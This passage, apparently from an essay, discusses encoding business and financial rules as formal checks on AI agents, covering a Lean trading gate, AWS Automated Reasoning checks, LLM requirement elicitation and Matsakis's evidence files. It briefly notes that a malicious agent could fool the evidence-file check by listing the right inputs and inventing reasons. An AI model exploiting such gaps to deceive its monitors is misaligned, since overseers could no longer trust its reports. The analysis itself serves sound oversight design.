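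Finance should be an easier case, since regulators have written so many rules. In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for AI agents that trade securities. Compliance officers, who make sure a firm obeys financial rules, write the trading limits in English. Aristotle, the theorem prover that found the trivial solution to an Erdős problem, translates them into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, a gate looks up facts such as the firm's available capital. The gate releases the trade only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof that the trade is within every limit.

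One of Rashie's sample limits forbids trades above 10% of the firm's "available daily capital". As a formula:

`for every trade t: value(t) ≤ 0.10 × available_capital`

Suppose the firm starts the day with $10 million. If "available" means capital at the start of the day, ten trades of $1 million each can use all of it. If it means whatever is left, each trade can use a tenth of the remainder, and after ten trades the firm still has $10 million × 0.9¹⁰, or about $3.5 million. Rashie's sample trade is an order for 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. Nobody knows that price until the order goes through, so someone has to tell the gate how to estimate it.

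The law does not settle these questions either. Rashie wants the protocol to satisfy Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to block orders above "appropriate" credit or capital thresholds but gives no figures. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff say that setting the dollar amount takes business judgment. They expect a broker to investigate each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to document its decision. A broker may buy software from a vendor, but it must do its own checks rather than rely only on the vendor's assurances.

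Brokers must also block orders that look like duplicates. Two identical orders a second apart may be a software fault or a deliberate strategy, and the broker has to decide how the gate should treat them.

Rashie therefore leaves the most important choices to the compliance officers. They also help test the translation during a trial period called "shadow mode", in which the system checks trades without blocking any and the firm compares its verdicts with the officers' own reviews. This could reveal that the formula uses the wrong meaning of "available", provided the agent makes enough trades on one day for the difference to matter. Rashie also relies on Lean's error messages to help Aristotle repair its translations, but both readings of the limit compile, so the wrong one would not produce an error. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows how often the verdicts and reviews would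 agree.

### How Amazon asks customers to check a policy

Amazon already sells a product with a more detailed procedure for this, called Automated Reasoning checks. It compares a chatbot's statements, such as "You are eligible for parental leave", with a company's formal rules and reports what it finds, but doesn't block anything. Amazon promotes it as a way for personnel staff and managers to encode their knowledge without going through technical specialists.

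The company uploads a document, and language models translate it into rules. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* warns that vague sentences translate poorly, and gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example. A better translator would not help much here, because the company has left the decision to its staff. The company has to work out what they would decide and why before it can use the checker.

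The customer then receives a fidelity report, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes as meant for subject experts who don't know formal logic. The report links each rule to numbered statements from the document and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. A high score means the rules match the document, which may itself be wrong.

The most useful step asks the customer about invented cases. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example about parental leave, in which the policy contains this rule:

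`full_time ∧ months_of_service > 12 → eligible`

The software presents a case for the customer to judge, in which a full-time employee with three months' service is eligible for leave. The customer gives it a thumbs down and explains why. The formula allows the case because it makes long-serving employees eligible without excluding anyone else. Making the implication run both ways would exclude this employee, but it would be wrong if the company also grants leave on other grounds. Lahiri reports that an automated test exposed a similar one-way implication in a program's specification.

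Asking about cases makes sense because people are poor at reading formulas. *Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) discusses human experiments with temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order and timing of events. It concludes that such formulas are not naturally readable and that experts in formal methods overestimate how readable they are.

Since June 2026, Amazon's software can also propose repairs when a policy fails a test. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, a policy wrongly treats a part-time employee with eight months' service as eligible for leave, because its only relevant rule grants leave after six months and does not mention part-time staff. The software can draft the missing rule, and the customer accepts or rejects it. But the software could detect the error only because someone had written a test about a part-time employee and knew the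 employee should not be eligible. If that person had been mistaken, the software could have proposed changing a correct rule to fit the test.

### Does AI remove the burden?

AI makes some of this work much faster. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, compares two ways of building a simulation. The one that used AI to review the specification early took about a sixth as long as the other, and the first program the AI generated from that specification was correct. The AI also suggested useful features nobody had requested, though it sometimes left out parts of longer specifications.

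*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) gives an example of work a model can take over. Matsakis, a designer of the Rust language who works at Amazon, is analysing which software libraries the company's groups of servers depend on. One requirement is that a group counts toward every library it can reach through a chain of replacements, but only once if several chains lead to the same library. Matsakis would trust an agent to turn this requirement into a formula, because the task is tedious but not very complex. The requirement already contains the important decision, to count each group only once per library.

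Models are worse at finding out what people have not yet put into words. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin et al., 2026) tested seven models as interviewers for 101 website projects. GPT-5.1 played a client whose opening request left out some requirements. The best model discovered only 32% of the missing requirements, and the models found almost none about visual style. Newer models may do better, and real clients may volunteer more or less than a simulated one.

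Another experiment is more encouraging. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcripts of 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company and a description of the company's tools. The model proposed automation that the interviewees had not asked for, and two of the company's experts rated an average of 75% of the proposals as useful. Recognising a good requirement is often easier than thinking of one, but the experts still had to reject the proposals that weren't useful. When the team asked the model to list only what interviewees had explicitly requested, 27% of its list was wrong even at the best setting.

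How much AI can help depends on whether the missing knowledge is a fact or a decision. A model may give a better account of what a foreign consumer law requires than anyone at the airline could, and a lawyer can check its answer against the text. But a trading firm has to decide how much of its capital it is willing to risk in a day, and until it does, there is no answer to look up. If the firm adopts a figure that a model recommends, it is relying on the model's judgment, and the gate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

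*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) concludes from early studies that AI shifts people's effort from writing specifications to reviewing them. Reviewing can be much quicker, so the total effort may well fall. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) warns that companies may also put less effort into finding out what they need once generating code becomes easy, which would be a worse reason for the total to fall.

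### Knowledge in labels and judges

Training and learned monitors need domain knowledge too. To train an agent to refuse improper cancellations, someone has to label example cancellations as proper or improper, or write instructions for a model that judges them. If a labeller misunderstands the 24-hour rule, the mistake spreads through many examples and then through the network's weights. An auditor can find "24 days" in a formula more easily than the same error in a trained model. The faulty answer keys in τ-bench, which required forbidden cancellations, were labelling mistakes of this sort.

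Formal rules are also easier to change. If the airline extends the period to 48 hours, an engineer edits one number. To change a trained agent, the airline would have to correct the labels, retrain it and test whether its behaviour changed in the right cases. A monitor that reads the written policy is easier to update than a trained agent, but nobody can be sure how it will apply the new sentence.

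On the other hand, a learned monitor can use knowledge that nobody wrote down for it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The formal check may accept this claim if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. A language model would probably flag the word "fake" without special instructions.

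### Evidence files

Matsakis proposes a way to combine a model's judgment with a deterministic test. One example is the requirement that a warning be "prominent" on every relevant form. Nobody is likely to write a satisfactory formula for "prominent", but an agent can look at the forms and catch many failures. Matsakis has the agent record what it looked at and why it reached its conclusion. For the airline, such an evidence file might contain:

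```
requirement:  the "non-refundable" warning is prominent
inputs:       booking_form   (version 7c1e)
              page_colours   (version 09ab)
reasons:      The warning is in large red type,
              directly above the "Pay" button.
```

Whenever someone changes the software, a deterministic test checks that the file exists and that the listed inputs are current. If a designer turns the red type pale grey, the version of `page_colours` no longer matches, and the test fails until an agent reconsiders the requirement. The test does not evaluate the agent's reasons for judging the warning prominent, so irrelevant reasons would not change the result.

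The method therefore offers little protection against a malicious agent, which can list the right inputs and invent a reason. An honest agent can also forget an input. If it never listed the form in the airline's phone app, a change to that form would not trigger a new review. Matsakis's tool, Habeas Codicem, reduces this problem by requiring the agent to include any function or test that the programmers have linked to the requirement.

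The method makes the judgment easier to inspect than one inside a trained network. A person or a more capable agent can read the reasons later and correct them, which is why Matsakis calls it a ratchet. Reservoir's *Mathematical finance, formally verified* describes a similar arrangement for Lean proofs, in which each entry includes a statement of how faithfully it represents the original result and a ledger records the exact inputs for each check.

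### When the world changes

A constraint can become wrong without anyone editing it. Rashie designed the Lean-Agent Protocol to satisfy several rules besides the SEC's. One was a 2011 bulletin on managing the risks of mathematical models, issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the bulletin on 17 April, the same month Rashie's paper appeared. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. A gate that enforced the old guidance would keep enforcing it after the withdrawal, and its proofs would remain valid.

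Engineers can automate part of the upkeep. Since February 2026, Amazon's policies have linked rules to the source document, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) explains. A test like the one for evidence files could flag every rule whose source sentence had changed. If a company reduced the service required for parental leave from 12 months to six, the test would flag the formula that needed updating. Someone would still have to review the formula, and longer policies need more review. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* says ten well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones.

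Some changes don't appear in any document. If a broker's customer loses half its business, last year's credit limit may be far too high even though the law and the broker's written policy haven't changed. The SEC therefore expects brokers to keep checking whether their thresholds are still appropriate. Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.
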